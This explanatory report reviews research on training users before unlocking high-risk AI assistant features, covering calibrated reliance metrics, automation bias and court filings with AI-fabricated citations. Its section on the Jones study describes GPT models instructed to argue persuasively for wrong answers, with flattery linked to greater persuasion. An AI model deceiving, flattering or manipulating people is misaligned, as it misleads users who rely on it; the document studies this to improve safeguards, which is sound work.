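# Training and testing users before unlocking high-risk features of AI assistants

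## What calibrated reliance means and how a competency gate is meant to produce it

A competency gate withholds an AI tool, or one of its riskier features, until the user has completed training or passed a test. Its goal is calibrated reliance, also called appropriate reliance, which means that the user accepts the system's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a competency gate at Stanford Medicine. Clinicians there must complete training before they can use ChatEHR, a chat window in the electronic health record that uses a large language model (LLM) to answer questions about a patient's chart. The training includes a video that covers the main features, offers tips on writing prompts and stresses that users must verify the output before they base a decision on it.

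Shah's team estimated that the average ChatEHR summary contained 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, all of which users should reject. Hallucinations are statements with no support in the record, such as a procedure that nobody documented. Inaccuracies are statements that contradict the record, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the chart has 3.5.

### The chain of assumptions

A training video does nothing to the error rate of the model. If it prevents harm, it does so through the user, and that takes four assumptions:

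1. Training changes what users know. A physician who has watched the video expects that a summary may contain an invented procedure.
2. Knowledge changes checking. The physician opens the original notes before relying on the summary, including on days when the clinic is running late.
3. Checking reduces harmful errors. The physician finds the invented procedure, and would otherwise have acted on it.
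4. A test, or the record of a finished course, shows who is ready. People who pass go on to check well enough, and people who would not check well enough fail.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Someone can watch a training video and learn nothing, or learn everything in it and still not check the AI's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that even skilled professionals accept plausible but inaccurate output, especially when they lack the time to evaluate it or have been taught little about where systems go wrong. Training can teach them where systems go wrong, but it doesn't give them more time to evaluate the output.

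Whether checking helps depends on the kind of error. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no identifiable pattern. If all of a system's errors were random and nobody could detect them, the best policy would be to always follow the system if it is more accurate than the user on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. There would then be no pattern of failure to teach users. ChatEHR is an easier case because a physician can catch even random errors by comparing the summary with the chart, but this takes up some of the time the summary was supposed to save.

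The gate acts only on the assumption about readiness, since it opens when it receives a score or a completion record. Of the two, completion is much easier to count. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a study of a search tool called Scout, reports that 3,258 care practitioners finished the required course in under five months. That figure counts the practitioners who gained access but doesn't measure how well they check Scout's output.

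### High-risk features and good-faith users

For the purposes of a gate, a feature is high-risk when its errors have serious consequences, when they are hard to notice, or when the system can take irreversible actions. Ibrahim and colleagues give examples of errors with serious consequences, such as a wrong suggestion that leads to an unsafe treatment plan, AI-written code that puts a critical security hole into a live product, and a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that an LLM had made up. The errors in the brief were also hard to notice because an invented citation has the same form as a real one, even though looking up a case is routine work for a lawyer. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis for Microsoft, add that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of generated text as signs that it is accurate,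 and that long output takes more effort to check than, say, an autocomplete suggestion.

When an action can't be undone, the user has to check it beforehand. Users can read a message the assistant has drafted before they send it, but an assistant with permission to send messages, delete files or run commands on a live server may finish before anyone has looked. Checking afterwards finds the error but doesn't repair it.

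Over-reliance is typically unintentional, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, and training is for users who would like to catch the error but don't. It isn't meant to stop people who intend harm, who may understand a tool's failures very well and would pass the test easily. An identity check has the opposite gap, because a valid hospital badge is no evidence that its holder reads AI summaries critically. One login screen can enforce both rules. On the hospital platform in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), login requires membership in a directory group, which users join by completing a mandatory AI literacy course (general instruction in how AI systems work, how they fail and how to check them).

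### Four outcomes of advice

If an AI output is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes. Passi and colleagues lay them out in a grid much like this one:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is correct. Both terms refer to behaviour, but trust is an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues point out that trust and reliance can differ, as when a customer distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the adviser's suggestion is the best option available. So a survey in which trained users report feeling more cautious is evidence about trust, but it doesn't show how they will respond to the next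 wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues use "dependence" for a long-run pattern in which people substitute the system for their own judgement and learning, whereas over-reliance happens one decision at a time.

The grid works better for a yes-or-no diagnosis than for generated text. A ChatEHR summary with two or three bad statements among many good ones is neither right nor wrong as a whole, and a physician who "accepts" it may have caught one bad statement and missed another. Reliance on this kind of output has to be judged claim by claim.

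Researchers also disagree about whether a single outcome can show that reliance was appropriate. Passi and colleagues cite an example from Fok and Weld, two researchers on AI explanations, in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI when it is wrong, the grid classifies this as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would judge the strategy instead, and following the AI was plainly the better strategy. They seem right about individuals, since one missed error is little evidence of whether a user is competent. The objection is much weaker over many decisions, because good strategies should produce good rates of appropriate reliance.

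### Accepting less, or telling right from wrong

Over-reliance can fall in two ways. The user may get better at discrimination, the ability to tell correct output from wrong output, or may accept less of everything. The second is a change in response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality.

How often a user accepts the AI's recommendations therefore reveals very little on its own. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who makes ten two-option decisions and accepts seven of the AI's ten recommendations, seven of which are right. If the person accepts the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person accepts all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, four decisions are correct. A person who accepts seven but cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones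 has an expected accuracy of 58%, which is worse than the 70% that comes from accepting all ten.

Several common measures of reliance don't account for whether the system was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), by Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju, gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer.

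Schemmer and colleagues wanted a measure that does contain one, and that also excludes coincidence. When a user's final answer matches correct advice, the user may have weighed the advice well, or may have held that answer all along. Their solution is to ask for the user's own answer first, then show the advice, then ask again, and to count only the cases where the advice contradicts a first answer:

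- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user was wrong, the AI was right and the user switched ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user was right, the AI was wrong and the user held firm ÷ all cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong.

RAIR and RSR each run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly calibrated user scores 1 on both. Schemmer's team measured both in a study of 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from a text classifier. When the advice came without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people were good at recognizing wrong advice.

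The two figures together make that reading hard to accept. An RSR of 71.9% means that participants gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, and they gave in to right advice 29.6% of the time. They usually resisted both, at about the same rate, so there is almost no sign that they could tell right advice from wrong.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick a signal out of noise, has an index for exactly this. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct advice that the user follows, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that the user follows, both counted only where the user initially disagreed. Then

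d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. The index d′ measures discrimination: it is zero for somebody who follows right and wrong advice equally often, and it grows as the two rates separate. The index c measures response bias, with negative values for people inclined to accept and positive values for people inclined to reject. The hotel-review averages without explanations work out at a d′ of about 0.04. When the classifier highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR barely moved, which lifts d′ to roughly 0.23. That is a real improvement if it holds up (the rise in RAIR was on the edge of statistical significance), but from a floor near zero.

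Berger's team pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks that included skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted the AI's advice in 34% of cases where it was correct and resisted it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and had a marked tendency to reject advice. On this evidence, under-reliance is the more common failure, and a course that only taught users to distrust the AI would make it worse.

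That result may not transfer directly to assistants like ChatEHR. In the studies where people answered first, they had an answer of their own to defend. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on a first guess, and that in many real decisions no one forms an independent answer before the AI is involved. A physician who reads a summary in place of the chart has no earlier answer to defend. RAIR and RSR also can't be calculated in that setting, since both require a first answer, so an evaluator has to use the rates at which users accept right and wrong output.

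### A worked example

Those two rates are enough to show how a training result can mislead. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. Suppose also that a user who rejects an answer works alone and gets the right answer 60% of the time, whether or not the assistant was right.

| User's behaviour | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
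| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 70% of right and wrong answers alike | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 74 |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |

In the middle row, the user keeps 56 right answers, rejects 30 answers and solves 18 of those problems, for a total of 74 right answers. In the bottom row, the user keeps 72, rejects 20 and solves 12, for a total of 84.

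The top row can represent a group of users before training, and the other two rows the same group after two different courses. Both courses reduced over-reliance. The course in the middle row cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 20 to 14, a 30% drop that would look respectable in an evaluation, but it left users with six fewer correct results than if they had never taken it. Response bias is nearly the same in the two trained groups (c is about −0.5 in both), but d′ is zero in the middle row and about 1.5 in the bottom row.

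If a user accepts a share *h* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the number of correct results is 60 + 32*h* − 12*f*. Rejecting ten percentage points more of the wrong answers gains 1.2 results, while rejecting ten points more of the right answers loses 3.2. Right answers are four times as common, so users have many more chances to reject one by mistake. A user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate, so the formula becomes 60 + 20*h* and the best available policy is to accept everything. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the equivalent for two-option decisions with any AI that beats chance. They show that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong should never expect to do better than the AI alone. Rejecting a right answer does more harm in two-option decisions because it always leaves the wrong one, and the user in the middle row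 would end up with 62 correct results.

Counting correct results treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they may not be for a high-risk feature. The user who accepts everything ends with 20 mistakes, all of them the AI's. The user in the middle row ends with 26, of which 14 are the AI's and 12 the user's own. If an accepted AI error does more than twice the damage of a user's own mistake, the middle row's indiscriminate caution is better than accepting everything. An organisation could defend a course on that ground, but it would have to argue that AI errors are that much more harmful. The user in the bottom row makes 16 mistakes, 8 of each kind, and does better than both other users whenever the AI's errors are at least as harmful as the user's.

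A fall in over-reliance alone does not show that training worked. The evaluator also needs to know whether users still accept right advice. Greater acceptance of advice can also be mistaken for better judgement. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and a general shift towards acceptance is enough to produce the overall gain.

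Researchers only partly guard against this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Thirteen measured over-reliance, eight measured under-reliance, ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR).

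## Why people accept wrong AI output

A user who accepts a wrong answer may not have looked for the error, or may have looked and found the answer convincing. Research on the first case began long before chatbots, with people who operate automated equipment, such as pilots.

### Attention under workload

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, connected two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a physician makes a commission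 error by prescribing the wrong dose because a summary misstated the patient's weight, and an omission error by missing an allergy because the summary left it out.

In Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model, complacency and automation bias overlap, and attention connects them. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. The outcome depends on how the person, the situation and the automation interact, and this interaction changes over time. It could reinforce itself. If a physician skips a check on a busy day and nothing bad happens, the next check may seem less necessary.

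People can become more likely to accept wrong output as a system improves, because each error takes longer to find. Suppose that one output in 50 is wrong and that a check takes three minutes. A user who checks everything spends two and a half hours for each error found. If one output in 500 is wrong, that rises to 25 hours. It is reasonable to check somewhat less as a system improves, and this becomes complacency only when the user checks less than the remaining errors justify. But a clinician with patients waiting has no easy way to tell when that happens.

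Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Both problems occurred in experts and beginners, and automation bias affected teams as well as individuals. These findings count against any gate that has no further safeguards once a user passes a course. Training could still be worthwhile without preventing automation bias entirely, for example if it halved the number of errors. The review also predates LLMs.

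Knowing which errors an AI assistant tends to make could help a busy user decide what to check. A physician who knows that AI summaries sometimes include procedures that never happened can check the procedure notes and skip the rest. But this knowledge doesn't give the physician more time, and some people follow wrong advice even after looking at all the information that contradicts it.

### A run of correct answers

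In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how an assistant's record affects people's willingness to follow it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool (it falls). The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right.

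Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in text chats of up to five minutes. The advisor was an OpenAI model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) told to argue for an assigned answer, true or not. In the first four chats, a helpful advisor always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth chat, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each chat.

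| Experiment | Feedback | Fifth question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | Participant unsure; assistant right about half the time | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | As in experiment 1 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people, chats only shown) | Yes | Participant right and confident; assistant always wrong | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | As above | 38% | – | 48% |
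| 4 (263 people, GPT-5 only shown) | Yes | Participant confident; assistant right about half the time | 90% | 55% | – |

Jones and colleagues summarise the 67% and 21% in experiment 3 as evidence that people who get feedback learn to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones. That is correct, but the result is less reassuring than it sounds. The assistant's fifth argument was always for a wrong answer, and participants had started with the right one, at an average confidence of 95%. The assistant with a perfect record still persuaded two-thirds of its users to abandon their correct answer.

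Over-reliance on the unhelpful assistant was 21% with feedback and 48% without it, but over-reliance on the helpful one was 67% with feedback and 38% without it. Feedback taught participants something useful, which assistant was usually right, but not how to tell when a usually reliable assistant was wrong. In signal detection terms, feedback changed how willing people were to accept each assistant's advice, but there was no sign in the experiment that it made them better at telling one assistant's good answers from its bad ones.

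Following a source that has been right four times out of four is often a good strategy, so it would be harsh to call these participants foolish. But a good average is little evidence that the source will be right about an unusual question, and a course taught beforehand could explain this. If the course could also teach users which questions are unusual, they would have a reason to check the fifth answer even after four correct ones. It could not give such specific guidance for random errors.

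### High trust from the first use

People often deferred to the assistant from the start. Jones and colleagues had expected nearly the opposite, that people would start out wary and defer once it had earned their trust. Their fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. In first-round disagreements, before either kind of advisor had a record, GPT-5 won people over 83% of the time, and human advisors did so 50% of the time. Across all rounds, the figures were 83% and 65%.

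With a helpful record, GPT-5's success rate rose from 83% to 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. This comparison was somewhat unfair because GPT-5 argued for the truth more often in the first round than in the last. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the rate rose from 74% to 90%. In both comparisons, most of the trust was there at the start. With a mixed record, GPT-5's success rate fell to 55%. Human advisors ended at 51% with a helpful record and 45% with a mixed one.

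The instructions told participants that the advisor might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically about its advice. The consent form also mentioned deception. Everyone received these warnings, so the experiments can't show whether the warnings helped, only how much trust can remain after a short warning like those many AI products display under the text box.

Initial trust still seems the most natural target for teaching before use, because people form it before they try the assistant. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up every fact in a database can learn that it doesn't. But the lesson may make people less likely to accept right answers as well as wrong ones.

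### Fluent and confident wording

In the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with an AI adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time, far below GPT-5's 83%. Part of the difference is probably the form of the advice, because an assistant that can argue is much harder to resist than one that only states an answer. In experiment 3, some participants had no conversation and saw only one line stating which answer was correct. When that answer was wrong, they accepted it 17% of the time, compared with 42% for participants who had conversations promoting the same wrong answers.

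The arguments helped participants tell true claims from false ones to some extent. Across the four experiments, participants who were 90% confident in their first answer were about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a true claim than of a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People mostly ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, which is where the arguments helped least. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

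Flattery in the assistant's opening message was associated with greater success, even after the researchers allowed for what the participant had written first. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did get more questions right, but they were no better at resisting the assistant. Those with a stronger disposition towards effortful thinking were somewhat better at it. If that pattern holds, teaching the subject matter may do less for resistance than getting people to work through the argument in front of them, and a short course is unlikely to change anyone's appetite for that. (Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the finding says little about real experts.)

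Fluent explanations cause a similar problem in medicine. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The researchers attribute this to the explanations being equally persuasive in both cases. Weighted by how often each case occurred, explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points overall, but they did so by making students more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong.

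Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. They deferred especially strongly when an LLM's explanation came first.

A course can teach users that polished prose is no sign of accuracy, but they still need a way to find out whether a claim is true. The lesson is most useful when they can compare the output with something else, such as a patient's chart, and least useful when they have only the AI's explanation.

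### Missing feedback

Without feedback, an assistant's record made no measurable difference to whether people followed it. On the fifth question of experiment 2, the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of participants, compared with 90% for the one that had been right four times. In the harder test of experiment 3, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded 48% and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

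Participants noticed some of the errors. During the first four chats of experiment 3, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true claims they had initially disagreed with and 48% of the false ones. They often rejected a bad argument without lowering their trust in the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. Even with feedback, participants' behaviour did not fully match their opinions. In experiment 1, participants rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed it 61% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 40%.

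The experiments exaggerate some features of ordinary use. Nobody paid participants for accuracy, the assistant misled them on purpose, and it was wrong every time, which few real products are. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time does far less damage, but its user needs feedback on an average of 20 answers to see one error. For advice about diet, money or careers, the outcome may come months later and have several possible causes.

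*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) shows that people can also fail to use feedback they receive. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. They decided whether to give each patient a new drug and saw at once whether that patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels had no bearing on the drug's effect. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

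Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

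The feedback was easy to misread. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries would think the AI's labels were right, even though the physician's own treatment decisions had created the difference. Detecting the error required comparing recovery rates among the treated patients in each group. In the second experiment, recovery rates were the same in both groups, but physicians would have seen roughly 16 treated "highly sensitive" patients recover and only 8 treated patients from the other group. The useless drug would seem to work to anyone who didn't also count the untreated patients.

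This is more consistent with Jones and colleagues' results than it first appears. Their participants saw the correct answer next to the assistant's, so they could tell directly whether the advice was right. The physicians saw outcomes that depended partly on chance and partly on their own actions. Feedback seems to be necessary for calibration when people can't judge the advice themselves, but it has to show clearly enough whether the advice was right for people to use it.

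Vinas and colleagues asked only 105 of the 223 physicians, those in the first experiment, to rate the AI's reliability, and asked them only once, after the last patient. The study therefore does not show that all 223 kept rating the AI as reliable. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, and a physician's rating did not predict how much the labels affected treatment. The study also had no group that saw the same labels without the word "AI". Internet volunteers in an earlier version made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers had not presented as AI-based, so any authoritative-looking label may have this effect. In practice, physicians would also have a medical history to consult.

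Teaching can give users some feedback in advance, through practice cases with known answers, but it can't supply feedback that is missing from the job itself. It could also teach users to make the comparison that the physicians missed. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might be better at making this comparison, but they did not test the idea. Physicians trained in AI have also followed wrong LLM advice.

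### Fabricated citations in court filings

Fabricated legal citations show the harm outside the laboratory, even though anyone who looks up the case can find the error. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI. It covers invented legal arguments as well as fake citations, but not every fake citation or every use of AI in court. On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor that downloaded the data. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the database had 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 for all of 2025.

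The true number is higher. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026), courts miss many invented citations, let others pass without comment, and often issue rulings that never reach a searchable database. In each case lawyers miss out on feedback, and a fake citation that nobody notices looks to them like a shortcut that worked.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin telling the news agency AFP that legal citations are easy for an AI to imitate because they follow a fixed format. His data also show that time pressure makes the problem worse. On the role of past success, he said in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that "AI is just too good — but not perfect". Specialised legal research tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's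 *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33%.

Lawyers have had three years of publicity about the risk of accepting wrong AI output. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the first famous case and hoped it would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. In October 2026, Ott (2026) wrote in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* that every lawyer knows the story.

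The rising number of cases doesn't show that knowing about AI's errors has no effect, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants now prepare with AI. The error rate may have fallen even as cases rose. Legal Reader reports an analysis in which people without a lawyer accounted for 60% of the American cases, and they may never have heard the warnings. Scott Schlegel, a judge on an American Bar Association task force on AI, told AFP that too many attorneys still don't understand the technology's limits, The Straits Times reports.

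A case from Louisiana is harder to explain by ignorance. A law clerk told a lawyer that the first draft of a brief, which the lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude, contained made-up quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, believing it was accurate. In May 2026 the judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

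## What happens when users are told about a model's limits

Most training before access consists of AI literacy lessons. Ibrahim and colleagues give the usual argument for these lessons, which is that people who understand a system's capabilities and limitations can better decide when to rely on it. For example, users often don't know that an LLM's explanation of its own answer can be inconsistent or unfaithful, and a lesson could teach them this. Published test scores don't help users much, because few people can tell what 85% on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, means for the question they are about to ask.

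That argument assumes that people who know about errors will check for them. Testing this assumption requires one group that gets the lesson, another that doesn't, and advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Several well-known studies lack one of these.

### Explanation alone

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had all three, but only 36 participants, all Estonian pupils in their last year of school. The researchers randomly assigned 19 to read a lesson about ChatGPT and the other 17 to read only its introduction, which described what ChatGPT is and what it does well. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full lesson. It explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and showed screenshots of real mistakes in arithmetic, logic and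 Estonian history. It also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong, and that several right answers in a row don't guarantee that the next will be right.

The pupils then worked through eight mathematics puzzles meant for children about four years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and half of these solutions were wrong. Pupils decided whether to use the solution, and those who declined picked from four other answers.

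| | Full lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right solutions rejected | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |

The difference in right solutions rejected was statistically significant, but the difference in wrong solutions accepted could easily be due to chance. The lesson made pupils more inclined to reject solutions and, if anything, worse at telling which ones to reject. The group averages give a d′, the signal detection measure of how well pupils told right solutions from wrong ones, of about 0.7 without the lesson and 0.4 with it.

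The paper's title is still stronger than its data justify. With so few pupils, the 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the lesson could have cut over-reliance substantially or had no effect. The small sample also weakens one of the researchers' arguments. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have made pupils accept fewer wrong solutions. Acceptance of wrong solutions did fall by seven points, so general aversion remains the simplest explanation, although the study was too small to distinguish a fall of that size from chance.

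Pupils could have spotted some of the errors without solving the puzzle. In one solution, ChatGPT gave an object's weight as minus 200 grams. In another, it gave a child's age as 6 when the puzzle listed the possible ages as 3, 8, 12 and 14. More than half of all pupils accepted each of these solutions. The lesson also didn't get pupils to take longer to decide. Those who had it took 1.56 minutes on average, compared with 1.64 minutes in the other group.

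Puppart and Aru found that pupils who spent longer on wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, and they connect over-reliance with fast thinking. This connection is less convincing because pupils who spent longer on right solutions also rejected more of those. Slower pupils may simply have preferred to do the puzzles themselves.

The lesson's practical advice was also hard to apply. Pupils were told to ask ChatGPT the same question several times in different words, ask for its reasoning, and look facts up elsewhere. But the exercise gave them a fixed screenshot of a solution to a logic puzzle, so the main check left was to solve the puzzle themselves, which few could do. Of the 69 times pupils rejected a wrong solution, they found the right answer only 22 times, compared with about 17 expected from guessing among the four options.

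Because of this, suspicion lost pupils more correct answers than it gained them. On average, pupils who read the lesson rejected about 0.3 more wrong solutions than pupils who didn't, which at that success rate gained them a tenth of a correct answer. They also rejected 0.7 more right solutions, and lost a correct answer each time.

The experiment exaggerates that drawback, however. When pupils declined a solution, the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options, so anyone who declined a correct solution was certain to get the puzzle wrong. Outside the experiment, a sceptical user can work through the problem and arrive at the same answer as the AI. Some pupils may also have declined solutions they didn't think were wrong, because the lesson had ended with a reminder that ChatGPT does not replace thinking.

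Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the text. That makes sense in a study of what the lesson teaches, but a competency gate that only records completion would let all five through.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which over-reliance fell significantly after participants were warned that a model performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. It may matter that this warning told participants when to be careful, whereas the Estonian pupils learned that errors could turn up anywhere, including in simple problems. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), also by Chiang and Yin, studies literacy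 lessons for people without technical training.

Surveys that compare people by how much they already know about AI are weaker evidence. In a study of antidepressant choices that Puppart and Aru cite, clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". Familiarity was not assigned at random, so the clinicians who knew more about machine learning may have differed from their colleagues in many other ways, such as confidence in their own prescribing.

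### Explanation with practice

A longer course can let people practise what they learn. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop explained how LLMs produce text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. The class then discussed common problems in LLM answers. Next, small groups each received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and judged the result. If needed, they revised the prompt or asked a further question. The workshop did not use the science problems from the later test.

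The test came two days later. Each pupil had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, and the other three were underspecified: they left out something important and tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. Nobody told the pupils about the difference. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked more questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

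| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who took the workshop accepted considerably fewer bad prompts and only slightly fewer good ones, which is the pattern good training should produce. The small drop for good prompts could be chance. Yet when Clerc and colleagues tested directly whether the workshop had a larger effect on bad prompts than on good ones, the result was not significant. Nor was the difference in average d′, which was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it. The pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers are better evidence of discrimination, because those who had taken the workshop distinguished significantly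 more sharply between answers to good prompts and answers to bad ones. The researchers kept no transcripts, so they inferred the quality of an answer from the quality of the prompt, although they had checked that bad prompts did produce poor answers.

The workshop's clearest effect was that pupils asked follow-up questions about twice as often after accepting a bad prompt. Within the workshop group, pupils who asked more follow-up questions tended to write better final answers. The comparison covers only underspecified prompts, so it doesn't show whether the workshop taught pupils when to ask or just to ask more.

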